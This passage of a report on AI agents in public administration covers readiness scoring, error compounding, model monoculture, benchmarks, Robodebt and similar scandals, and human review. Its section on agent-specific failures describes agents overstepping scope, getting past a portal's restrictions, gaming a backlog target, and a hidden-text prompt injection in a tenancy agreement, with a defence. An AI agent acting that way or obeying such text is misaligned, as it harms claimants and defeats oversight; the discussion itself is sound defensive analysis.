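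The framework's main finding is that half of the functions (35) have high or medium readiness. Eight of them score exactly 1.0, the minimum for medium readiness, so a slightly stricter threshold would cut the share to 39%. The framework also gives the share of public-service functions with high readiness as two-thirds, but it lists only three of 15 in that group. The two-thirds figure is correct only if it includes functions with medium readiness.

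Another weakness of the formula is that high potential can cancel out high risk. Cybersecurity monitoring has the same risk score as payment processing, 2.67, but ranks first among all functions, largely because its potential score is the maximum of 4. A government might prefer to set a limit on K that applies regardless of potential. The scores are expert judgements of typical conditions, not results from tests of agents. They are most useful for deciding where to run a pilot, and the World Economic Forum advises governments to rescore every function locally.

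### What an office needs first

Public bodies face considerable pressure to adopt AI agents. In a Capgemini survey of 350 public bodies, 90% planned to explore or deploy agentic AI within two to three years, although exploring it can involve very little work. The research firm Gartner expects organisations to cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or weak risk controls.

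Officials from several countries formed the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government to study how public bodies should govern these systems. In the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, they agree that agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep agents safe and trustworthy. This is the members' shared judgement, not a measurement or the OECD's position. It is consistent with the deployments above, for which governments have published figures on use and time saved but not on errors.

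Before an office buys an agent, it has to put the process online and write down its steps, because an agent can't follow a claim that exists partly on paper and partly in a caseworker's memory. The office should also remove steps that no longer serve a purpose, or the agent will just repeat them faster. The Inter-American Development Bank's *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026) lists process redesign among the conditions for adoption, along with governance, leadership and systems that can exchange data.

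Sources disagree on how good the data must be. *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents can read scanned documents, handwritten notes and badly matched databases, which reduces the need to clean up records first. The World Economic Forum counts fragmented data as a barrier. The tenant's claim suggests that both are partly right. An agent can read a crumpled payslip, but it cannot tell that the tax register is a month out of date unless someone has recorded when each entry was made.

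Useful records may also be held by different departments. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance* describes a British trial in which the energy, benefits and tax departments combine data to find households that need help with energy bills. The combined data would be useful even without an agent.

An office then needs legal authority to share the records and to let software take a step that the law may reserve for an official. Ilves and colleagues leave open when an agent's output becomes a legitimate act of the state. The problem is greater when the agent belongs to the applicant. Marie Eichholtzer, the World Bank specialist, says existing systems are strong at confirming who a person is, but a way to confirm that an agent is authorized to take a particular action is still "to be built". If the tenant's agent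 withdrew her claim, the office could confirm her identity but not whether she had agreed to the withdrawal.

Finally, the office needs staff who understand both the casework and the system. The German Federal Employment Agency expects about 35% of its workforce to retire or leave by 2032. These departures make agents attractive, but they also remove the people best able to correct them. Britain is trying to build this knowledge from the start. City AM's *Whitehall leans on AI to fix failing public services* reports that Anthropic engineers work alongside civil servants on the assistant for job seekers so that the government can maintain it in house.

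### Whether adoption makes a state more resilient

Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of Estonia, and his colleagues argue that the best preparation for a world shaped by AI is to be very good at using it. Their paper comes from the Global Government Technology Centre Berlin, which the World Economic Forum helped to found. A longer edition followed in October 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Agentic State*.

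One argument for using agents is that they add capacity. Agents that handle routine claims leave caseworkers free for difficult ones, and when claims surge, an office can run more copies of an agent far sooner than it can train new staff. Agents can also take the first steps in an emergency, such as answering calls for help and sending out repair teams, before officials can meet.

Another argument for using agents is speed, because attackers and claimants already use AI and a government that reads every submission by hand will fall behind them. Software already blocks some floods of malicious internet traffic without waiting for a person. The argument is weaker for casework, where the law may require an official to make the decision, no matter how quickly an agent reads the file.

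Supporters of using AI agents in government cite Ukraine as an example of continuity. Friends of Europe's *The agentic state* describes how the country moved critical systems into the cloud within days of the full-scale invasion in 2022 and kept the state functioning. This is good evidence for portable systems and adaptable institutions, but it predates the use of current AI agents.

Critics reply that agents add new points of failure. Continuity planners ordinarily focus mainly on whether a system is running. Think Digital Partners' *Agentic AI raises national resilience questions for governments and enterprises* (2026) reports that an agent can be running and still be acting outside its limits, so planners also have to know whether it fails safely and whether people can step in quickly. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) goes further,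 claiming that no government is prepared for how unpredictable agents are, but it illustrates this with an invented stock-market panic.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh describe real cases, including false accusations of benefit fraud against about 35,000 Dutch families. They argue that a caseworker's mistake harms one person, while an agent's may affect thousands before anyone notices. Their cases involve older automated systems, so the evidence shows how far an automated error can spread but not how often agents make one. Ilves and colleagues give an example of an agent that processes routine benefit claims with over 97% accuracy. Across a million claims, that could still mean almost 30,000 wrong decisions. Whether this would be an improvement depends on how many mistakes staff make now, so an office should measure that before it automates.

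The effect on resilience also depends on what an office does with the time it saves. Suppose 100 caseworkers each handle 10 claims a day, and agents raise this to 20.

| Choice | Claims a day with agents | Claims a day if the agents fail |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all 100 caseworkers | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Keep 50 caseworkers | 1,000 | 500 |

If normal demand is 1,000 claims a day, the office that keeps its staff can absorb a doubling of demand and loses nothing in an outage, provided its caseworkers still know how to work without the agents. The office that halves its staff has no room for a surge and loses 0.5 × 10 = 5 service-days in a 10-day outage, which leaves it less safe than it was before it adopted the agents. Ilves and colleagues expect both that administrative spending will collapse and that resilience will improve, but an office like this spends most of its money on caseworkers, and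 it cannot call on them when the agents stop if it has let them go.

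## Errors in automated decisions and how they spread

An AI agent that takes a claim from receipt to payment may read a dozen documents and query several registers, and a mistake at any step can spoil the decision. Even a low error rate at each step adds up. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is:

P = pⁿ

Twenty steps at 99% reliability give 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, so nearly one file in five contains at least one error.

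| Reliability of each step | All correct after 5 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

For 99% of 20-step files to be free of errors, each step could fail only about once in 2,000 attempts.

Errors are independent if a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. In casework, a file that is hard at one step is often hard at the next, for example because the claimant has three part-time jobs. In the extreme case, the same 1% of files go wrong at every step and the other 99% come out right. At the opposite extreme, no file has more than one error, and 20% of files go wrong over 20 steps. An error rate of 1% per step can therefore leave anywhere from 80% to 99% of files correct. When errors cluster, fewer files go wrong overall, but the same people suffer most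 of the errors.

Checks between steps can stop an error before later steps build on it. If each step has a 1% error rate and a check after it catches 80% of errors for staff to correct, the rate falls to 0.2% and about 96% of 20-step files come out right. A single check at the end would do as well if it also caught 80% of the faulty files, but the reviewer would have to find one wrong figure in a finished file that opens with a fluent letter. If the final check caught only half of the faulty files, about 91% of all files would be right.

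Frequent checks can delay correct work. If each of 20 independent checks wrongly flags 2% of correct files, about a third of those files will be held up (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). An office may do better with a few checks placed just before the steps that are hardest to reverse, such as a payment or a change to a register.

### Failures peculiar to agents

A conventional program with a faulty rule still performs only the function its programmers gave it, but an AI agent chooses some of its own steps, so it can also go wrong by doing something nobody planned.

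An AI agent may exceed its scope. An agent with access to email that has to confirm a tenancy might write to the landlord, revealing that the tenant has claimed benefits. The message helps with the task, but no official authorised it. The OpenAI agent that got past the restrictions on Australia's Medicare portal was likewise working on an ordinary research question.

An agent may also pursue the wrong objective because the office described the right one badly. If managers tell it to reduce the number of open claims, it could close incomplete ones instead of asking for the missing documents. Managers would see the backlog shrink while claimants lost money. A second measure, such as the share of closed claims that people have to resubmit, would expose the problem.

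Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives both its instructions and the data it processes as text. Conventional software can keep the two apart, but no marking reliably stops a language model from following instructions in an applicant's document. For example, a landlord who wants the rent paid directly to him could add a line in white type to a tenancy agreement, telling any AI system that the tenant has already consented. An official who opens the agreement won't see the line, but an AI agent will read it and may act on it, possibly without the tenant's knowledge.

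Filters can catch instructions in familiar wordings, but attackers can keep rephrasing them until one gets through. Dividing the work between a model and a separate program limits the damage. The model reads the document and may return only fixed fields, such as the rent and the start date. The program acts on those fields and never sees the document. An attacker cannot pass an instruction through a field that accepts only a number, but can still pass a false number.

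Errors can also reach other agencies' records. Suppose an AI agent misreads a letter and records in a shared register that a tenant has moved out. Overnight, the tax office cancels her discount and the benefits office stops a payment. When she complains, an official looks for a second source and finds that the tax file also shows she has moved, but the tax office copied that entry from the register. Correcting the register may leave the copies wrong, so an office needs to know who received an entry as well as how to undo its own change.

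### When many offices use one model

Officials who decide separately tend to make different mistakes, so a person wrongly refused by one still has a fair chance with the next. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises a theoretical argument by Kleinberg and Raghavan that institutions using the same model share its errors and lose the benefit of several decision-makers.

Measurements suggest that the overlap is large but incomplete. For *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), researchers recorded which forecasting questions copies of the same model got wrong. The correlation ρ between their errors was 0.68, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The number of independent opinions that n copies are worth is:

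n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68)). A simulated market of ten agents answered 67.6% of questions correctly, no better than a single agent (70.2%).

Appeals offer less protection when the reviewer relies on the same model that made the original decision. Suppose an office uses a model to decide a million claims, gets 5% wrong, and all 50,000 people affected appeal. A reviewer who makes independent mistakes at the same rate would leave 2,500 wrong decisions standing. If the reviewer relies on the same model, and it repeats half of its original mistakes, 25,000 would remain.

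Buying models from different suppliers protects less against shared errors than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. If that pattern holds, offices that each buy the best model available will increasingly make the same mistakes.

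Kim and Garg's team also simulated employers that each use a randomly chosen model to pick a quarter of applicants for interview. Even with 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3%. But random choice is an unrealistic comparison, because all the employers had the same job description and some applicants suited it badly. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that any measure of excess agreement depends on what one assumes independent models would do, and on which models and questions one includes. The 60% figure has the same weakness, since even unrelated models would tend to pick the same wrong answer if a question had only one tempting one.

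*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises research showing that, for many tasks, several equally accurate models can reach conflicting results for the same person. A claimant near the borderline may therefore be rejected only because of which model her office bought, and if every office bought that model, they would all reject her.

Once someone finds an error shared across offices, a single correction can fix it in all of them, whereas a thousand caseworkers making their own errors may each need correcting. But a shared error is harder to find when other offices' results all seem to confirm it, and it is harder to notice than a supplier's model that has stopped working altogether.

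### What existing benchmarks leave out

Officials often use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method, to judge whether an agent is reliable. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) uses research on public administration to work out what such a benchmark should contain. The paper mentions six criteria but names and scores only five, shown below. The last two columns show how closely people agreed with each other, and with a language model, when applying each criterion to a sample of papers. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

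| Criterion | What a good benchmark does | Agreement among people | Agreement of people and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process-based | Tests meaningful tasks that depend on one another | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Realistic | Uses real work and data, in realistic proportions | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Specific to the public sector | Tests government work or work under the same legal demands | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Cost | Reports what it costs to run the agent | 0.64 | 1.00 |
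| Fairness | Compares results for different groups of people | 0.48 | 0.79 |

The team searched for papers on agent benchmarks and had a language model assess 1,304 of them (the methods section gives 1,312). To validate the screening, the five researchers labelled 54 papers by hand, with two people labelling each paper. They compared their labels with the model's and revised the definitions and the model's instructions over three rounds.

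No benchmark met all the criteria. Fewer than 2% of the papers reported fairness, about 21% reported cost, and 78% reported neither. Only one paper reported both. Only eight benchmarks were both process-based and specific to the public sector. They covered courts, climate finance, logistics and security, and none came close to the work of an office that pays housing benefit.

The weak agreement on the process-based criterion is less of a concern because the model applied that label too often, to 27% of the sample compared with 9% for people. These errors made a complete benchmark easier to find, and the model still found none. However, the model may have overlooked some benchmarks relevant to the public sector, since it applied that label to 15% of the sample and people applied it to 24%. The team also told it to exclude health care, a large part of government work in many countries. The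 survey dates from January 2026, so someone may have published a better benchmark since then.

Rystrøm's team accepts that general benchmarks can still measure useful abilities, such as producing text in a required format. They recommend treating each missing criterion as a limit on what an office can infer from a score.

### A test before deployment

An office can build a more relevant test from its own closed cases. The agent should handle each case from receipt to draft letter, because a test of the calculation alone would miss an error in fetching the income record. Experienced caseworkers should decide the test cases again, since an old decision that nobody appealed may still be wrong. The agent has to beat the caseworkers' own error rate.

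Difficult cases need more than their natural share, or a few hundred ordinary files will hide them. The test should also include deliberate traps:

- a hidden instruction in an attachment
- a register entry that is out of date
- a missing document
- a request that the agent has no authority to carry out

An agent can handle the same file differently on different days, so the office should run each case several times. It should report results separately for groups such as disabled claimants and people who write in a second language, and count the staff time spent on corrections as a cost.

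Tests also have to be large to rule out rare errors. If an agent makes no serious error in n cases, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A clean result on 300 cases is compatible with an error rate of 1%, or 10,000 people in a million. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with no serious error.

Using another language model to mark so many cases would save money, but it can distort the result. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. People would still need to mark enough cases themselves to measure that distortion.

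After the test, the office can run the agent on live claims without acting on its output, and compare that output with staff decisions. This tests the agent on current forms and laws, but it saves no work during the trial period.

### Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Older automated systems provide the best evidence of what happens when a government acts on wrong results at scale. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, tried to recover overpaid benefits by comparing the earnings recipients had declared with those their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax figure often covered a whole year, and the scheme divided it evenly across the fortnights it covered.

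A hypothetical worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other half, declaring everything correctly. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 a fortnight (an invented rule), she appears to owe 0.5 × 800 × 13 = A$5,200. Students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, according to *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who advised the later public inquiry.

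Officials had long used mismatches with tax data to choose about 20,000 files a year for manual review, and had contacted employers where necessary. According to the inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the new scheme was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, about 14 times as many per year. Recipients now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Only about 40% of recipients in the pilots made contact, so officials could have foreseen that most debts would arise because people did not respond. The department also left the compliance team's phone number off its letters to push people online.

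*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*.

In 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging might not comply with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging. After public criticism, the department paused the scheme in January 2017. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April that it was lawful, and the scheme resumed. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the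 Ombudsman. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

Tribunals also ruled against averaging in individual cases. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the department rejected their reasoning but did not file appeals, which would have made the rulings public. People who challenged a debt could therefore win while the scheme kept charging everyone else. The scheme stopped only after the government's most senior legal adviser found in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

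Michigan's MiDAS system made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits between 2013 and 2015. It spread employers' quarterly wage figures evenly across weeks, sent claimants an online questionnaire about any mismatch, and could treat a failure to respond as fraud. Penalties reached four times the alleged overpayment. The state accused about 40,000 people. When it later reviewed some 22,000 decisions the system had made without staff, about 93% proved wrong. Many claimants had stopped checking their online accounts and discovered the accusation only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds, after the deadline to appeal. Michigan refunded about $21 million. A further $20 million settlement won final court approval only in 2024.

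In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a statistical model trained on past cases to pick out risky applications, with nationality as one of the inputs. Officials reviewed the files it selected without being told why those families had been chosen. Other families came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies, without any model. The harshest part was the authority's reading of the law, under which a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs could have to repay a whole year's benefit. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. It offered victims at least €30,000 each, but redress has cost billions of euros and was still unfinished five years later.

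Robodebt and MiDAS applied rules that people had written, and the Dutch model only scored files for officials, so none of these systems was an AI agent. Researchers often overlook such differences. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed papers for their typology of government AI and found that 41% drew conclusions broader than the system studied could support.

The lesson about scale and the danger of treating silence as an admission do apply to agents. An agent that gives a claimant ten days to reply, then treats her silence as an admission, would produce the same injustice if she never saw its message. According to the benchmark study, research on the Dutch and Michigan cases often attributes the failures to too much attention to the decision itself and too little to the steps before and after it. An office testing its first agent could easily repeat this mistake.

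Robodebt's errors were easy to trace, however, because one rule had caused them and the government could identify every debt that relied on it. An AI agent may treat similar files differently, so there may be no single faulty rule to search for and the victims could be much harder to find. Better technology would not have solved Robodebt's worst problem, because the software did what its designers intended and officials concealed the legal doubts. If someone in charge had wanted to know whether the debts were accurate, a test against a few hundred sets of real payslips would have exposed the false ones.

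### Redress for wrong decisions

The government settled a class action by Robodebt's victims in 2020 and paid about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, on top of refunding or cancelling the debts. Evidence from the public inquiry then led to an appeal, and in June 2026 a court approved a second settlement of A$548.5 million. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Most of that appears to be the illegitimate debts themselves, so it is not directly comparable with the A$1.7 billion that the wider package was meant to save over five years. Compensation and legal and administrative costs in the two settlements come to about A$660 million.

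The second settlement lets victims choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) suggested fixed payments of A$750 to A$1,750 for people who had paid towards a false debt. Someone who became ill may receive far more through individual assessment, but this requires medical evidence. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the lawyers expect to make the fixed payments by March 2027 and to begin paying individual awards in mid-2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended. Administering the settlement may cost A$60 million. A flat sum is quick but gives some people too little and others too much. A government could pay it first and let people with larger losses claim the difference later.

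Stopping an error early is much cheaper than correcting it later. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, recommended that the benefits agency generally stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it. It also proposed publishing the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, telling senior officials about significant tribunal rulings, and giving a public body the power to audit automated systems.

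An office that uses AI agents could record why it reverses each decision. If it normally overturns ten decisions a month because of wrong income figures, and one month it overturns 60, it should suspend similar decisions and reopen those already made, including those affecting people who never complained. It also has to tell every other office that received the wrong figures, because a refund from one agency doesn't correct a tax record that shows income the person never earned.

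## Human review of agents' work

Governments often want a person to check an agent's work before it takes effect, because an office that acts on a wrong decision has to trace it, repay the person and correct other agencies' records. They expect human review to make decisions more accurate. Review may also make decisions lawful, since many statutes give the power to decide to an official, and it leaves someone who can explain a refusal and answer for it. A review can serve some of these purposes but not others. An official who approves a refusal of housing benefit after four seconds may supply the legal authority without having checked the case. An auditor who studies the file a month later may find the mistake but have no power to change the decision.

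Officials can review an agent's decisions before they take effect, while the agent is running, or afterwards. With prior approval, the "human in the loop" of level 2, no award takes effect until an official accepts it. With live supervision, an official watches the running system and steps in when something looks wrong. An agent that decides 10,000 claims in 24 hours issues about seven a minute, so a supervisor who takes 20 minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent lets through about 140 decisions. With later checking, officials examine finished decisions and reverse the wrong ones. Later checking suits a small payment that the office can correct next month, but not a decision that makes someone lose their home.

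Reviewing individual files does little to prevent errors when the rule itself is wrong. A reviewer who carefully applied Robodebt's averaging rule would have approved the false debts.

### How many reviewers it takes

If officials spend 3 minutes on each of those 10,000 decisions, the review takes 500 hours a day. With 7 working hours per person, the office needs about 71 full-time reviewers, each judging 140 files a day. Three minutes is long enough to read a letter but hardly long enough to compare a payslip with a tax record. At 10 minutes a file, the office would need about 238 people.

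A business case for automation can easily leave out the hours staff spend on review. In *AI and Government Workers* (2025), a report for the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, Samantha Shorey warns that tools meant to save time can add to the workload of frontline staff. Rushing the review is also risky, because studies discussed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) suggest that people rely too heavily on a machine's advice when they are short of time or the task is complex.

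Reviewers also make mistakes of their own. Let N be the number of decisions, p the share the agent gets wrong, c the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and w the share of correct decisions that they wrongly change. The number of wrong decisions after review is:

N × [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)w]

The table assumes that reviewers correct half of the agent's errors and spoil 1% of its correct decisions.

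| Agent's error rate | Wrong decisions before review | Errors that remain | Errors that reviewers add | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 90 | 590 |
| 5% | 500 | 250 | 95 | 345 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 99 | 149 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 25 | about 100 | about 125 |

Reviewers who reduce errors in the work of an inaccurate agent can add errors to the work of an accurate one. When an agent gets 0.5% of decisions wrong, review reduces errors only if reviewers spoil fewer than about one in 400 correct decisions. An office therefore needs to measure both the share of wrong decisions its reviewers correct and the share of correct decisions they spoil before it can claim that review makes its decisions more accurate.

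### What a random sample can find

Checking a sample costs much less. If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance of seeing at least one error in n random checks is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.5% of an agent's decisions are wrong, checking 600 random decisions gives about a 95% chance (1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰) of finding at least one error. At 3 minutes each, the checks take 30 hours, or about one working day for four people. The 95% figure assumes that checkers recognise every error they see. If they miss half, the chance falls to about 78%. If only one decision in 1,000 is wrong, even 600 perfect checks have just a 45% chance of finding an error.

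A sample of this size gives only a rough idea of the error rate. If checkers find three errors in 600 files, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.5%, or between 10 and 146 wrong decisions a day.

Random checks can miss errors that affect a small group. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 daily claims come from people with several part-time jobs, and the agent gets 20 of those wrong. A random sample of 600 claims has a 30% chance of missing all 20. If the office picks 30 files from that group alone, it is almost certain to find at least one of the errors. The office still needs random checks to find errors in groups it does not suspect.

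Sampling protects the system better than it protects individuals. If an office makes 10,000 decisions a day and 0.5% are wrong, 50 people a day receive a wrong decision, and a sample of 600 will include three of them on average. The other 47 lose their money just as they would without any checks. They get it back only if the office works out what caused the three errors and reopens similar cases, or if they notice the mistake and appeal. An office that relies on samples therefore has to give clear reasons in its letters and make appeals easy.

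### Experiments on automation bias

People show automation bias when they act on a system's wrong advice, or fail to act because it raised no alarm. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that reading under extreme stress.

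*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food stamps but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the eligibility rules, without outside help. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance, which let them set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels between 53% and 100%.

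| Accuracy of the chatbot | Accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Better chatbots improved caseworkers' accuracy, but wrong suggestions reduced it considerably. On the 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion, the control group answered 38% correctly. A correct suggestion raised this to 73%, and a wrong one cut it to 18.5%. The loss was greatest on easy questions, where a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04.

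These figures imply that a chatbot can raise average accuracy while misleading many people. On those 35 questions, a chatbot that was right just 36% of the time would leave average accuracy unchanged (0.73 × 0.36 + 0.185 × 0.64 ≈ 0.38). An office that measured only the average would see an improvement and miss the claimants who received worse advice than before.

Caseworkers with the best chatbots scored 76%, but they would have scored at least 96% if they had copied every suggestion. Giving a person the last word therefore lowered the score by about 20 percentage points, the same effect as in the bottom rows of the review table. The result may not carry over fully to officials who approve finished files. Officials can look up rules, which the participants were asked not to do, and more than a third of the participants failed an attention test. However, the participants were not under the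 time pressure of having 140 files to finish by the evening.

Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify a military target. The cadets then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Overall, they were less prone to bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same experiment earlier. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was also closer to what it deserved. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and lessons on AI explain the difference, but accept that they cannot prove it. West Point also selects its students carefully, and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey.

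The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface design and whether people are accountable for the result. A single figure for how often officials catch errors would therefore be of little use. Human review also does not guarantee fairness. In an experiment summarised in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants choosing whom to interview from small sets of applicants tended to copy the racial bias in an AI system's recommendations.

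Better agents may also make reviewers less alert. Kahn's team cites a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An official who has approved 200 correct files in a row may understandably check the next one less carefully. An office can counter this by mixing in files with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, as long as it removes those files before making any payments. A reviewer who catches 60 of 100 planted errors has a c of about 60%, and the office can use some of the correct files to measure w.

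### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that such policies can do harm. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He found that almost none of them rests on evidence that people can do the job the rules give them.

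Most of the evidence suggests that human reviewers do not reliably correct the errors of automated systems. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do override risk-assessment software, but often to detain defendants it recommends releasing. Explaining an algorithm's output is a popular remedy, but it can make people trust the output more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

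Green's larger claim is that such oversight helps agencies justify flawed algorithms, because they can point to an official who has the final say. The algorithm's buyers take the credit when it works, but the official gets the blame when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who bought and deployed the system should have been held accountable for the arrest.

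He finds a contradiction in the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced after seeing a computer-generated risk score. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider such scores as long as they used their own discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the sentence would have been the same without the score. But software is useful only if it sometimes changes decisions, in which case it needs to be good enough to do so.

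The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied the Pennsylvania county that scores families for the risk of child neglect, during a period when its software sometimes displayed the wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Green cites this study as an exception. In *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) likewise found that workers rarely changed a decision to match the score. They thought the algorithm gave too much weight to old records and had too little information about a family's circumstances.

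However, workers who resist a machine's scores aren't necessarily correcting its errors, since a worker who ignores every score will ignore the accurate ones too. Only the Pennsylvania study shows staff telling right scores from wrong ones. Those staff also had information the software lacked, because they had spoken to the person who reported the family. An official who sees only the file an agent has prepared doesn't have that advantage.

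Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a reviewer cannot verify at the time of review. Many casework errors are easier to check. An official can compare the rent in the file with the rent on the lease in seconds, if the screen shows both. His argument therefore applies most strongly to risk scores and judgements, and less to checks of documents and calculations.

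Green would keep people involved, but he wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision and to show by experiment that staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the agency could use the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology in this way. He would let an algorithm decide largely alone when the decision needs little discretion and tests have shown the algorithm to be trustworthy, because too much human involvement could make the results worse.

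Green's procedure puts responsibility on the people who choose the system, but elected councillors can also approve a bad one, and a council could not hold a hearing for every small agent that drafts letters. Green limits the procedure to high-stakes uses and accepts that involving the public well is an unsolved problem. Gosciak and colleagues show that the experiments he asks for are feasible. Theirs took three months and 125 people, which an agency that decides 10,000 claims a day could manage.

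### What the law requires

The main laws and rules differ on whether a person must make the decision, be able to stop the system, or only be available afterwards.

| Rule | What it requires | Which decisions it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | A right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, with exceptions; people may often ask for human intervention | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects |
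| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Suppliers must build systems that people can understand, override and stop | High-risk uses, including eligibility for essential public benefits |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, as of 2021 | Human intervention during the process and a final decision by a person | Federal decisions with a high or very high impact |
| US budget office memorandum M-25-21, April 2025 | Suitable human oversight, trained operators, and human review on appeal where appropriate | "High-impact" uses of AI by federal agencies |

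Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Green argues that an agency could escape it by having an official click "approve". European regulators reject this reading. The UK's ICO, for example, says that a decision still counts as solely automated if a person has just rubber-stamped it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it.

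Regulators can find rubber-stamping hard to recognise. Some guidance treats constant agreement with the machine as a warning sign, which makes sense when the algorithm is mediocre, but a perfect reviewer of an agent with an error rate of 0.5% would change only one decision in 200. An official under pressure to prove independence might overrule correct decisions. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch would be better evidence.

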